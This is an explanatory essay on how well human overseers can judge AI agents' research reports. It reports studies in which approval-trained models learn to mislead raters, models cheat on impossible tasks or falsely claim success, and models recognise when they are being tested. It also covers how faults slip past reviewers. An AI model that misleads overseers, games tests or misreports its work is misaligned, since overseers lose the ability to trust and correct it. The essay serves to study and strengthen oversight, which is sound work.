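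Neither study tests how well people choose research questions. No people made the choices in Kanke's study, and Zhong and colleagues treated human choices as the standard.

### Where there is something to learn

The strongest evidence of learnable regularities comes from AI research with a clear measure of success. Cues in written descriptions can help predict which of two published methods will do better, and the results of one experiment can help predict those of the next. People have shown skill at choosing experiments when they get quick results, but not at predicting from descriptions which method will do better, although a trained model can do this.

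That difference suggests that researchers might improve with practice. They could read pairs of older ideas, predict the winner and then look up the answer, much as chess players guess a master's next move. They could go through hundreds of pairs in the time it takes to carry out one idea. None of these studies tested this kind of practice with people, so it is unclear whether researchers could learn what the model learned, or whether some of its cues are too faint for anyone to notice.

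There is no comparable evidence that researchers are skilled at judging which safety question matters most, or whether a test is informative about a more powerful system. Researchers sometimes agree on which proposal is better, but nobody has checked whether the proposals they prefer turn out to be more useful. These judgments may have learnable cues, but we can't tell from the existing studies.

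The overseer's unease about a finished report falls somewhere in between. Part of it may be a sense that a gain is too small to trust, and TasteVal suggests that good researchers know how to check this. But no one in these studies asked overseers to record a vague suspicion before checking a report. Doing so would take fairly little extra work for results that someone plans to reproduce anyway, and the reproductions would show how often the suspicions were justified.

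## How AI output can make an overseer's cues unreliable

An overseer who recorded their suspicions could learn how often those suspicions were right, but the record would stay useful only while the same signs went with the same faults. Fire commanders can usually rely on this, because the signs of a weakening floor don't change when an officer learns to notice them. But developers train AI systems on ratings from the people who judge their work, which can change how that work looks without changing how good it is.

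### How a cue stops working

Training of this kind, called approval training, usually has three steps. First, people rate a system's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they adjust the original system over many rounds so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An answer's correctness affects the training only to the extent that the raters can recognise it.

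Clear prose is one cue that AI output can make unreliable. Researchers who understood an experiment and took care over it could usually describe it clearly, and careless work was often described in muddled prose. So a busy reviewer could learn, perhaps without noticing, to trust well-written reports. If the same reviewer then rates an AI system's reports during training, the well-written ones get higher marks. The system learns to write every report clearly, including the faulty ones, because it can do that without learning to run better experiments.

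Suppose 60 of every 100 reports are sound and 40 are faulty. Before training, 80% of the sound reports and 20% of the faulty ones are clearly written. After training, 95% of both kinds are clearly written.

| | Clear and sound | Clear but faulty | Chance that a clear report is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| After training | 57 | 38 | 60% |

After training, a clear report has the same 60% chance of being sound as any other report. A reviewer who accepts clear reports and rejects the rest would have judged 80 of the 100 reports correctly before training but only 59 afterwards. Clear reports still read the same way, so the reviewer may feel as confident as before. This is one way a learning environment can become wicked, in Hogarth's sense.

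The same training may also improve the work. If it raised the number of sound reports to 80 out of 100, clear and unclear reports would both have an 80% chance of being sound. The reviewer would do fairly well by accepting everything but could not tell which 20 reports to reject.

### Polished papers and tailored letters

Something similar has already happened to scientific writing, although the cause was the wide availability of AI writing tools, not training on these reviewers' ratings. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether the authors had used AI, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed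 journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

The reversal does not show that AI made anyone's research worse. Authors with weaker results may have relied on AI more, and the method probably missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily. The study also measured quality by the reviewers' verdicts. If complex language had simply impressed reviewers, the AI-assisted papers with the most of it should have done better, so at least some reviewers must have been responding to something else, such as weak content or a style they had come to dislike. The data end in June 2024, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers respond to current models' writing.

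Kostakos (2026) proposes in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers mostly disregard the writing, now that anyone can produce competent academic prose on demand. This advice is sensible but may be hard to follow, because good prose could influence reviewers without their noticing, just as an irrelevant number can.

Employers on the website Freelancer.com changed which cues they used after the site gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters, in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after the launch. They measured how closely each letter matched the job description, which had previously helped predict whether the employer would contact the applicant. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained most from the tool, so letters from good and bad writers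 became more alike.

The correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 52%, starting in the first month. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs and are harder to fake.

Experienced people can therefore notice fairly quickly that a cue has become less useful, even without being told which cases are affected. But these employers had some advantages over an overseer. They saw about 50 applications for each job, so a sudden increase in well-tailored letters was easy to spot, and they had another good cue in reputation scores. Cui and colleagues measured whom employers contacted, which does not show whether their new choices were better. The switch to reputation scores may have made it harder for good newcomers to find work.

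### Which mistakes are left

Training can also change which mistakes an AI system makes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

For example, suppose an agent's reports contain 80 faults of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100 faults. If training then reduces each kind by the percentage that reviewers caught, eight faults of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. At the same catch rates, reviewers now catch nine of these 26 faults, or 35%.

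The reports in this example are much better than before, and the number of faults that reviewers miss has fallen from 26 to 17. The danger is that the overseer won't know how much the reviewers' catch rate has fallen. If it were still 74%, nine caught faults would suggest that about three had slipped through, when in fact 17 did. Bowkis and colleagues also think that errors could become harder to spot as training continues, and that AI research which has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research. For it to contain more, training would have to add hidden faults, or the harder work that people give to more capable agents would have to produce more of them.

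AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. A reviewer with years of experience of human researchers has had no reason to look for this mistake. It is easy to fix once someone points it out, so the only difficulty is that the reviewer learned from different mistakes.

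Other leaks could be much harder for a person to see. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models single texts and asked who had written them. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model might therefore recognise that another AI had written the situation it was given, even if the file name did not reveal this. Models that suspect they are being tested may not behave as they would in ordinary use, which makes their observed behaviour a weaker cue. The UK AI Security Institute discussed this problem in December 2026.

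A larger volume of AI output makes these problems worse. A reviewer who reads ten reports with one fault each and catches 90% of the faults misses one. With 100 such reports, the same reviewer misses ten, or 30 if hurrying lowers the catch rate to 70%. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) cites a rise of about 42% in submissions to the journal *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT, and notes that weak manuscripts now arrive well written and with citations that pass automated checks.

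Many AI errors are still easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The developers could measure this because they knew any apparent success must be false. An overseer who does not know whether a task is possible would find such errors harder to catch.

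### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged a model's answers before and after approval training. It is the best-known experiment on this question but is now mainly of historical interest, partly because its small models are long out of date and partly because other researchers found serious problems with it.

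In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, and could test it themselves. The researchers knew the right answers. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. They did not have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

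| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but afterwards they invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. The untrained model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made its errors easy to catch. Wrong programs from the trained model were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The students tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more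 tests.

These effects would be strong evidence that training makes cues such as consistency and passing a few tests unreliable if ordinary approval training had produced them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training was not ordinary. In the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The program also cut off some of the programming problems.

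When they corrected these faults for the general reward model and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They then put the missing-information problems back but kept the newer model. Accuracy hardly rose above guessing, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but may not be enough to explain why it learned to mislead.

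Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also shorten their training texts, and that hiding the passage imitated the conditions of real raters, who don't have time to check a long document. Many raters are short of time, but a rater who has skimmed a passage still knows more than one who has never seen it.

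In their critique, Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. The judges in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, and the critique does not change that result. But the experiment no longer shows that standard training has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

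Both sets of results fit the explanation that a system becomes more accurate when its reward depends on the truth. The system's accuracy improved when the reward model could see the passage. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correct answers misled people much less often when the models were wrong. If this explanation is right, approval training is most likely to make an overseer's cues unreliable on questions where raters cannot check the answer, including the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks in safety research.

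### Checking an answer and becoming surer of it

People may check an AI system's work badly because they already expect it to be right, even if nobody has trained the system to persuade them. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on how confirmation bias affects people who oversee AI.

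The researchers chose questions that most people could not answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was usually right, but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to the model GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the answer it gave when asked directly. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

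Reading both arguments helped participants in the cases that matter most for oversight, those where the model was wrong. They were more accurate because they moved less towards the model's answer. But they also moved less towards that answer when it was right, and their stated probabilities were less accurate overall. The arguments seem to have made them more sceptical in general, but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

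The model had the wrong answer in 192 cases, one for each participant, but participants still gave the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by asking questions in different ways. Inconsistency was still a useful cue with this model, although the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment weakened that cue, among others.

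The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave an estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, gave a second estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

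The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, both again about as often as the model. Specialists later looked at the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

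This reasoning is not foolish in a single case. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 10% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure of an answer and finds no contradiction should become 82% sure. Someone who finds one should drop to 43%. But averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall:

0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% ≈ 66%

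Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, so they were probably giving too much weight to their failure to find a problem, or ignoring problems they did find. The set had only 12 wrong answers, so a few especially misleading questions could also have contributed. Participants' judgment was still of some use, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

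Recchia and colleagues warn that experts might do better than their participants, and that their study tested only simple methods of oversight. An overseer who has trained language models for years knows better where to look than a freelancer with a question about surgery. But an expert can also feel that a search has found nothing wrong when that search was unlikely to find the fault.

### A contrary result

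*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed account of careful checking makes reviewers less careful, using five AI models as the reviewers. Each model judged whether a recommended restaurant met all of a customer's requirements. It could see short excerpts from reviews of the restaurant, and whenever the recommendation was wrong, one excerpt revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the account of how the recommendation had been made, from no account to a long one with a false claim that the requirement the restaurant failed had been checked.

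The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors, however detailed the account. But longer accounts led some of them to reject more correct recommendations. The most affected model rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most detailed one. The two most advanced models hardly changed.

The reviewers were AIs and the tasks were simple, so people judging research might behave differently. Still, a false claim of thoroughness did not outweigh evidence in plain view. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find the evidence in unfamiliar subjects, which may be why they did so much worse. The results also show that an overseer who has learned to distrust polished work may start to reject good work for being polished, a problem that studies of gullibility can miss.

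### Spotting AI-written text

People can learn some of the regularities in AI output very well, but most are bad at telling whether AI wrote a text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews several studies in which accuracy was close to chance, including one where academic reviewers classified abstracts in their own field. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found the same for news, based on 2,318 judgments of text from six families of models.

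Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group who could tell AI-written articles from human ones. They began with five people and 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the five rarely or never used chatbots for writing. On average, these four identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled just over half of the human ones as AI-written, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people like the fifth, who did about as well.

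These five experts went on to judge 300 articles, including some that the researchers had altered to disguise their origin. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one. The experts looked for words that chatbots overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The non-experts relied on cues that sounded reasonable but did not work, such as unusual vocabulary and a neutral tone. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, although people make more.

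The experts received no training or feedback during the study. They had probably had plenty of feedback before it, because someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows the chatbot wrote it. They meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions quite well, because the cues were stable and the experts had seen many examples whose origin they knew.

Their skill did not always carry over to new models. One expert relied heavily on spotting typical ChatGPT vocabulary and had never used Claude, a rival chatbot. On articles by Claude, this expert's detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, and the share of human articles wrongly flagged rose from zero to 30%. Another expert, who treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, had caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in earlier rounds. After OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, this expert caught only 17% of its ordinary articles and none of those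 that the researchers had told it to make more human. The other four experts still caught at least 90% of the ordinary ones, so the majority verdict remained reliable.

The experts' average confidence fell only slightly with the new model, from about 4.4 to 4.2. A drop that small would be a poor warning that one of the five experts had lost almost all of the ability.

None of these studies retested the five on the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how long their skill lasted. The cues have not disappeared. Desai and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the earlier study, found that the AI model Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 written by people. But some of the cues it uses may be too subtle for human readers.

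AI detectors can rely on fragile cues too. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because a date in it predated chatbots. When it used this argument about AI-written prose that expressed a human's ideas, its accuracy at judging who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

Overseers of AI agents usually already know that an AI wrote the report, and recognising its style does not tell them whether the result is right. For them, the more useful lesson from the five experts is that skill depends on the particular model. An engineer who has read hundreds of one agent's reports may have learned which phrases tend to accompany a skipped test or an exaggerated gain. Some of those phrases may mean nothing in the next version's reports, and the engineer can find out which only by checking reports again.

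## Which judgments an overseer can accept whole, and which need more

An engineer who has learned to read one agent's reports may be a poor judge of the next version's. The same engineer may also be good at spotting bugs and have no skill at telling whether a model is safe. To accept a judgment whole is to act on it without asking for reasons or checking the work, and whether this is wise depends on the kind of judgment. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

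1. Is there a stable link between something the overseer can observe and the outcome?
2. Has this overseer seen how earlier judgments turned out?
3. Did anyone follow up the cases the overseer rejected?
4. Do the present cases resemble the past ones?
5. Did developers train the system to please this overseer, or people with similar tastes?

The questions about links and outcomes come from Kahneman and Klein, and those about rejected and unfamiliar cases come from Hogarth and colleagues. The last question is needed because of approval training. Trust is more reasonable when the first four answers are yes and the last is no. The answers don't add up to a score, because a person gains nothing from seeing thousands of outcomes if no cue predicts them.

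The cue also has to reach the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for evidence of a problem among everything else they see. The evidence has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In Epoch AI's test, one write-up left out repeated runs. Even a very experienced reader could not have seen them, so access to the logs would have been more useful than better intuition.

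### Eight judgments

The table applies the questions to eight things an overseer might have to judge. In the last column, "data" means that someone has measured how well people make the judgment, and "argument" means that the placement is based on reasoning about the feedback people get.

| Judgment | Stable link? | Outcomes seen? | Rejected cases followed up? | Like past cases? | Trained to please? | What to do | Basis |
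|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What object is in a photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Accept | Argument |
| Whether a text is readable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, with little harm | Accept | Argument |
| Whether code has a bug that tests will soon reveal | Yes | Yes, quickly | Sometimes | Often | Often | Accept if the change is easy to undo | Some data, mostly argument |
| Which short experiment to run next | Yes | Yes, quickly | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Accept, and run it | Data |
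| Whether code will be easy to maintain for years | Probably | Late, if at all | Rarely | Less and less | Often | Get other evidence | Argument |
| Which research direction to pursue | Unknown | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Often | Get other evidence | Data on agreement, argument on accuracy |
| Whether proxy tests show that a model will behave safely | Unknown | Not in the cases that matter | No | No | Possibly | Do not accept | Argument |
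| Whether a new model is safe overall | Unknown | Not in the cases that matter | No | No | Possibly | Do not accept | Argument |

People are good at recognising everyday objects because they have seen so many and have usually found out quickly when they were wrong. This wouldn't apply to medical scans or to images designed to fool the viewer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats writing as another fuzzy task that people can supervise reliably. Readers know a text is hard to follow when they get lost. Approval training does little harm here, because a text that readers find clear is clear to them. But a specialist may not notice what would confuse a newcomer, and a readable report can still be wrong.

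An overseer's impression that code works is less reliable. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment on approval training accepted many wrong programs even though they could test them. An overseer can still accept such an impression because tests will soon correct it if it is wrong. That protection is weaker if the agent wrote the tests, or if its training rewarded it for passing similar ones.

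The evidence for accepting expert judgment is strongest when the expert is choosing the next short experiment. The experts in TasteVal showed real skill at this, and a bad choice does little harm. People have not shown the same skill at predicting results from a description alone.

Programmers can probably recognise some signs of code that will be hard to maintain, such as the same logic copied into several places. But many leave a project before they see the consequences, and nobody maintains the version they rejected. What makes code easy to maintain may also be changing. If AI agents do most of the maintenance in five years, whether a person finds code awkward or elegant may not predict whether it will cause the agents trouble.

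Choosing a research direction has even worse feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* counts steering a body of research as one of the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The TASTE study measured whether safety researchers agreed, not whether they were right.

Researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that such models are often easy to catch because they write down their intentions while reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. An overseer who learns from these models gets practice at noticing open misbehaviour. A more capable model that hid its intentions would be a different kind of case, and this practice might give the overseer only a false sense of familiarity with it.

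An overall safety assessment depends on these inferences and on how someone combines them. Early assessments may rely implicitly on surveys of research staff, which add up many unexplained judgments. Nobody learns whether a model would have been safe if developers hold it back, and a model released without incident may still be dangerous in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

Some overseers may judge the lower-placed questions well but currently have no way to show it, so a lower placement is not evidence that overseers judge a question badly.

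### Six kinds of experience

An overseer's past experience can differ from the present situation in several ways, each with a different remedy. Hogarth and colleagues use a personnel manager to illustrate six possible relationships between the two, and all six have counterparts in AI oversight.

| Past experience and new cases | An overseer's version | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | A program that fails to compile never runs, in the past or now. | Nothing more |
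| They match except for random error | Someone repeated every experiment the overseer judged, and new reports come from the same agent doing the same work. Lucky runs still cause some mistakes. | More cases |
| Experience leaves out some cases | The team repeated only the experiments in reports the overseer accepted. | Checking some rejected reports |
| Experience includes cases that no longer occur | The overseer learned to look for crude errors, and training has since removed them. | Starting a new record for each version of the agent |
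| They overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | Projects the overseer liked got more computing power and better engineers, so they did well. | Giving some other projects the same resources |
| They have nothing in common | The overseer relies on how confident a report sounds, which is unrelated to whether it is right. | Finding a different cue |

Several of these problems can occur at once. For example, a new version of an agent may make fewer crude errors while the team still checks only accepted reports. More experience would solve neither problem and could make the overseer more confident.

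Hogarth and colleagues also describe censorship bias, in which people cannot observe anything beyond a certain point. A manager can see when an employee fails to finish the assigned work, but when the employee does finish, the manager can't see how much more they could have done. Similarly, an overseer who tests a model's hacking ability learns little from a perfect score, because the test may have been too easy to show what the model can do.

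### Hidden faults

The five questions can show that skill is possible. To find out whether a particular overseer has it, someone has to compare that overseer's judgments with known answers. The simplest way is to mix test cases into the overseer's ordinary work without identifying them.

Suppose a colleague prepares 100 reports, plants a serious fault in 20 of them and confirms that the other 80 are sound. The overseer reads each report briefly and either flags it as suspicious or accepts it.

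| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The overseer caught 70% of the faulty reports and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. Of the 78 accepted reports, six (7.7%) are faulty. If the overseer had accepted every report, 20% would have been faulty, so the review helps.

Whether 7.7% is low enough depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Suppose a full check takes four hours and always finds the fault. Checking all 78 accepted reports would take 312 hours and find six faults, or 52 hours per fault. If a missed fault in a routine experiment wastes two days of someone's time, the overseer should accept these reports as they are. If it could lead a company to release a dangerous model, finding it is worth 52 hours of checking.

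These figures are imprecise because the test used only 20 planted faults. The overseer found 14 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88% for the overseer's true detection rate. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, between 3% and 13% of accepted reports could contain a fault. If the overseer had found 140 of 200 planted faults, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

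The colleague also chose how many reports would be faulty. If half of real reports had a serious fault, the same overseer would accept 15 faulty reports for every 45 sound ones, so 25% of the accepted reports would be faulty. If only 5% of real reports had one, 1.7% of accepted reports would be faulty.

More seriously, planted faults may be unlike real ones. People can plant only the mistakes they think of, and changing a number in a finished report may leave a visible inconsistency elsewhere. The faults in real AI reports may be mostly ones that survived training because reviewers missed them. If the overseer caught only 35% of those, 13 of the 20 faulty reports would get through and make up 15% of the accepted reports. An overseer who takes the test often may also learn the habits of the person who plants the faults.

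*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. These errors might look more like the ones AI systems make, but errors an agent hides deliberately may still differ in kind from those it makes by accident.

Overseers can partly avoid this problem by thoroughly checking a random sample of real reports, including ones they accepted. This takes a lot of work and gives only modest certainty. If a thorough check of 30 accepted reports found no faults, almost 10% of all accepted reports could still be faulty. The check also finds only faults that the checker can recognise.

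### Research that is already finished

Completed projects provide harder test cases without anyone having to invent a fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests collecting the notes, code and intermediate documents from these projects to test how well AI agents can continue the work. The same records could test an overseer, who would read them up to a certain date and predict what happened next.

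Neither the overseer nor any AI assistant should have seen the results. The collection also needs to include failed projects, because an overseer who saw only published successes could score well by being optimistic about every project.

A company could test programmers' judgment of long-term maintainability by showing them changes that colleagues made five years ago to unfamiliar software and asking which ones later caused trouble. The software's history would contain many of the answers. Judgments about research directions are harder to test this way because there is no record of what would have happened if people had pursued other directions.

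### Giving more weight to better judges

Organisations often have several experts but none they know to be reliable. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the classical model, also known as structured expert judgment, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. It gives more influence to experts who have done well on questions with known answers.

The experts answer target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An overseer might predict that a new training method will gain one point when someone repeats the experiment, with a range from a one-point loss to a five-point gain.

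An expert who answers ten calibration questions should expect about one true value to fall outside the stated range. If three do, the expert may have been unlucky, since a perfectly accurate expert would do this badly or worse 7% of the time. That probability falls to about 1% for four and 0.2% for five. The method scores the expert's accuracy using a probability of this kind that also takes the middle estimates into account.

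Experts could keep the truth inside their ranges by making the ranges uselessly wide, so the method also scores narrowness and multiplies that score by the accuracy score. Accuracy scores vary much more between experts than narrowness scores do, so a very narrow range cannot make up for usually being wrong. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

In a study of damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the final estimate used only two of the experts. Colson and Cooke found that, across 33 studies, only 87 of 320 established experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

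In six expert panels that Colson and Cooke mention, the experts' ratings of each other correlated with publications and years of experience but not with performance. So if an AI company asked its staff whose judgment to trust, they might mostly name senior colleagues.

Weights could also reflect luck on the calibration questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested this by repeatedly setting the weights with about 80% of the questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. In 42 of 49 studies, weighting by performance gave a better overall score than treating all experts equally. The weighted forecasts were slightly less accurate statistically but considerably narrower. Randomly shuffling answers between members of each panel did not reproduce the large differences between the original experts, so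 those differences were not just chance.

Much of the improvement in single best estimates came from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that a simple average of the experts' middle estimates was typically about 1.65 times as far from the truth as the middle of the performance-weighted forecast, and 1.46 times as far as the middle of a forecast that combined everyone's full range of uncertainty equally. An organisation without good calibration questions could therefore still gain most of this improvement by combining the ranges equally.

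The calibration questions have to resemble the target. Performance on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict how well experts will do in their own field. Colson and Cooke describe the ideal target as something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Scientists may have data on the substance from other organisms. Researchers can likewise study weaker AI models when predicting how a much more capable one will behave. But toxicologists have compared many substances in animals and people, while nobody has made the corresponding comparison for AI models that exceed human ability. A safety researcher might earn a high weight on questions about today's models and still deserve none when predicting the behaviour of much more capable ones.

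### Consistency without answers

When there are no known answers, it is still possible to ask whether a judge is consistent. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, which David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed in 2003, compares how much a judge's scores differ between cases with how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again:

index = variation between different cases / variation between repeated judgments of the same case

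Both kinds of variation are mean squares, which statisticians use in an analysis of variance. Suppose two reviewers score three reports out of 100, then score them again a month later.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 82, then 78 | 52, then 48 | 22, then 18 | 1,800 / 8 = 225 |
| Second reviewer | 70, then 50 | 60, then 40 | 50, then 30 | 200 / 200 = 1 |

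The second reviewer's opinion of the same report varies as much from month to month as it does between reports, which is a good reason not to rely on it. The first reviewer clearly responds to something in the reports, but it could be the writing. The index would still be 225 if Report A were both the most polished report and the only faulty one.

A low index can therefore rule a judge out, but a high one doesn't show that the judge is right. On tasks with known answers, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting, people with a high index also tend to be more accurate, though the relationship is only moderate. It may be weaker for AI output, because approval training can produce consistent, misleading features that raise a reviewer's index without making the reviewer more accurate. The reviewer must also have forgotten the first set of scores before giving the second, or the second set will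 only reflect memory.

### An alarm, not a verdict

An intuition that isn't reliable enough to settle a question may still help an overseer decide what to check. In the example with 100 reports, the overseer flagged 22. Checking only those would take 88 hours, compared with 400 for all 100, and would find 70% of the faults.

Hospitals already use intuition like this. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that many early warning systems include a nurse's worry as a reason to escalate a patient's care, even when other signs look normal. The nurse does not have to prove that the patient is getting worse before someone comes to examine them.

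A doctor's gut feeling that something is wrong with a child is more useful as a warning than as a final judgment. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, doctors had this feeling about 42 children, 23 of whom (55%) had a serious bacterial infection. They had no such feeling about 120 others, 23 of whom (19%) also had one. Half the infected children therefore caused no unease, so sending a child home because nothing felt wrong would have been dangerous. When fully qualified paediatricians felt uneasy, 64% of the children had an infection, which suggests that experience made the feeling more reliable, though this figure is based on only 14 children.

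False alarms can take a lot of time to check. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study in which acting on gut feelings could have caught two of six serious illnesses that doctors missed, but with 44 false alarms. That is 22 unnecessary examinations for each very ill child caught, which is reasonable. At the same rate, an overseer whose checks take four hours each would spend 88 hours on false alarms for each extra fault caught, which might be too much for a routine report.

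A feeling may also add nothing to what people already know. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But once the researchers accounted for other factors, the feeling was not associated with children returning for another consultation. The feeling may only have summarised symptoms the doctors had already recorded, or the extra treatment may have worked, which would make a correct feeling look mistaken.

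The wording of the question also affects how many false alarms an overseer raises. *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* found that only 17.5% of parents whose children were not severely ill said they were not worried, but 72.7% said no when asked whether the child seemed particularly ill or something was seriously wrong. At those rates, an overseer reading 80 sound reports would raise 66 false alarms if asked "Does anything worry you?" and 22 if asked about serious faults. A company that wants to use its overseers' suspicions should choose one question and keep asking it.

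Treating intuition as an alarm also improves the overseer's feedback. An overseer who checks suspicious reports instead of rejecting them all learns which suspicions were wrong. Randomly checking a few reports that raised no suspicion would provide feedback on the problems intuition misses. Over time, the overseer could review the correct alarms and try to work out what caused them, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses.

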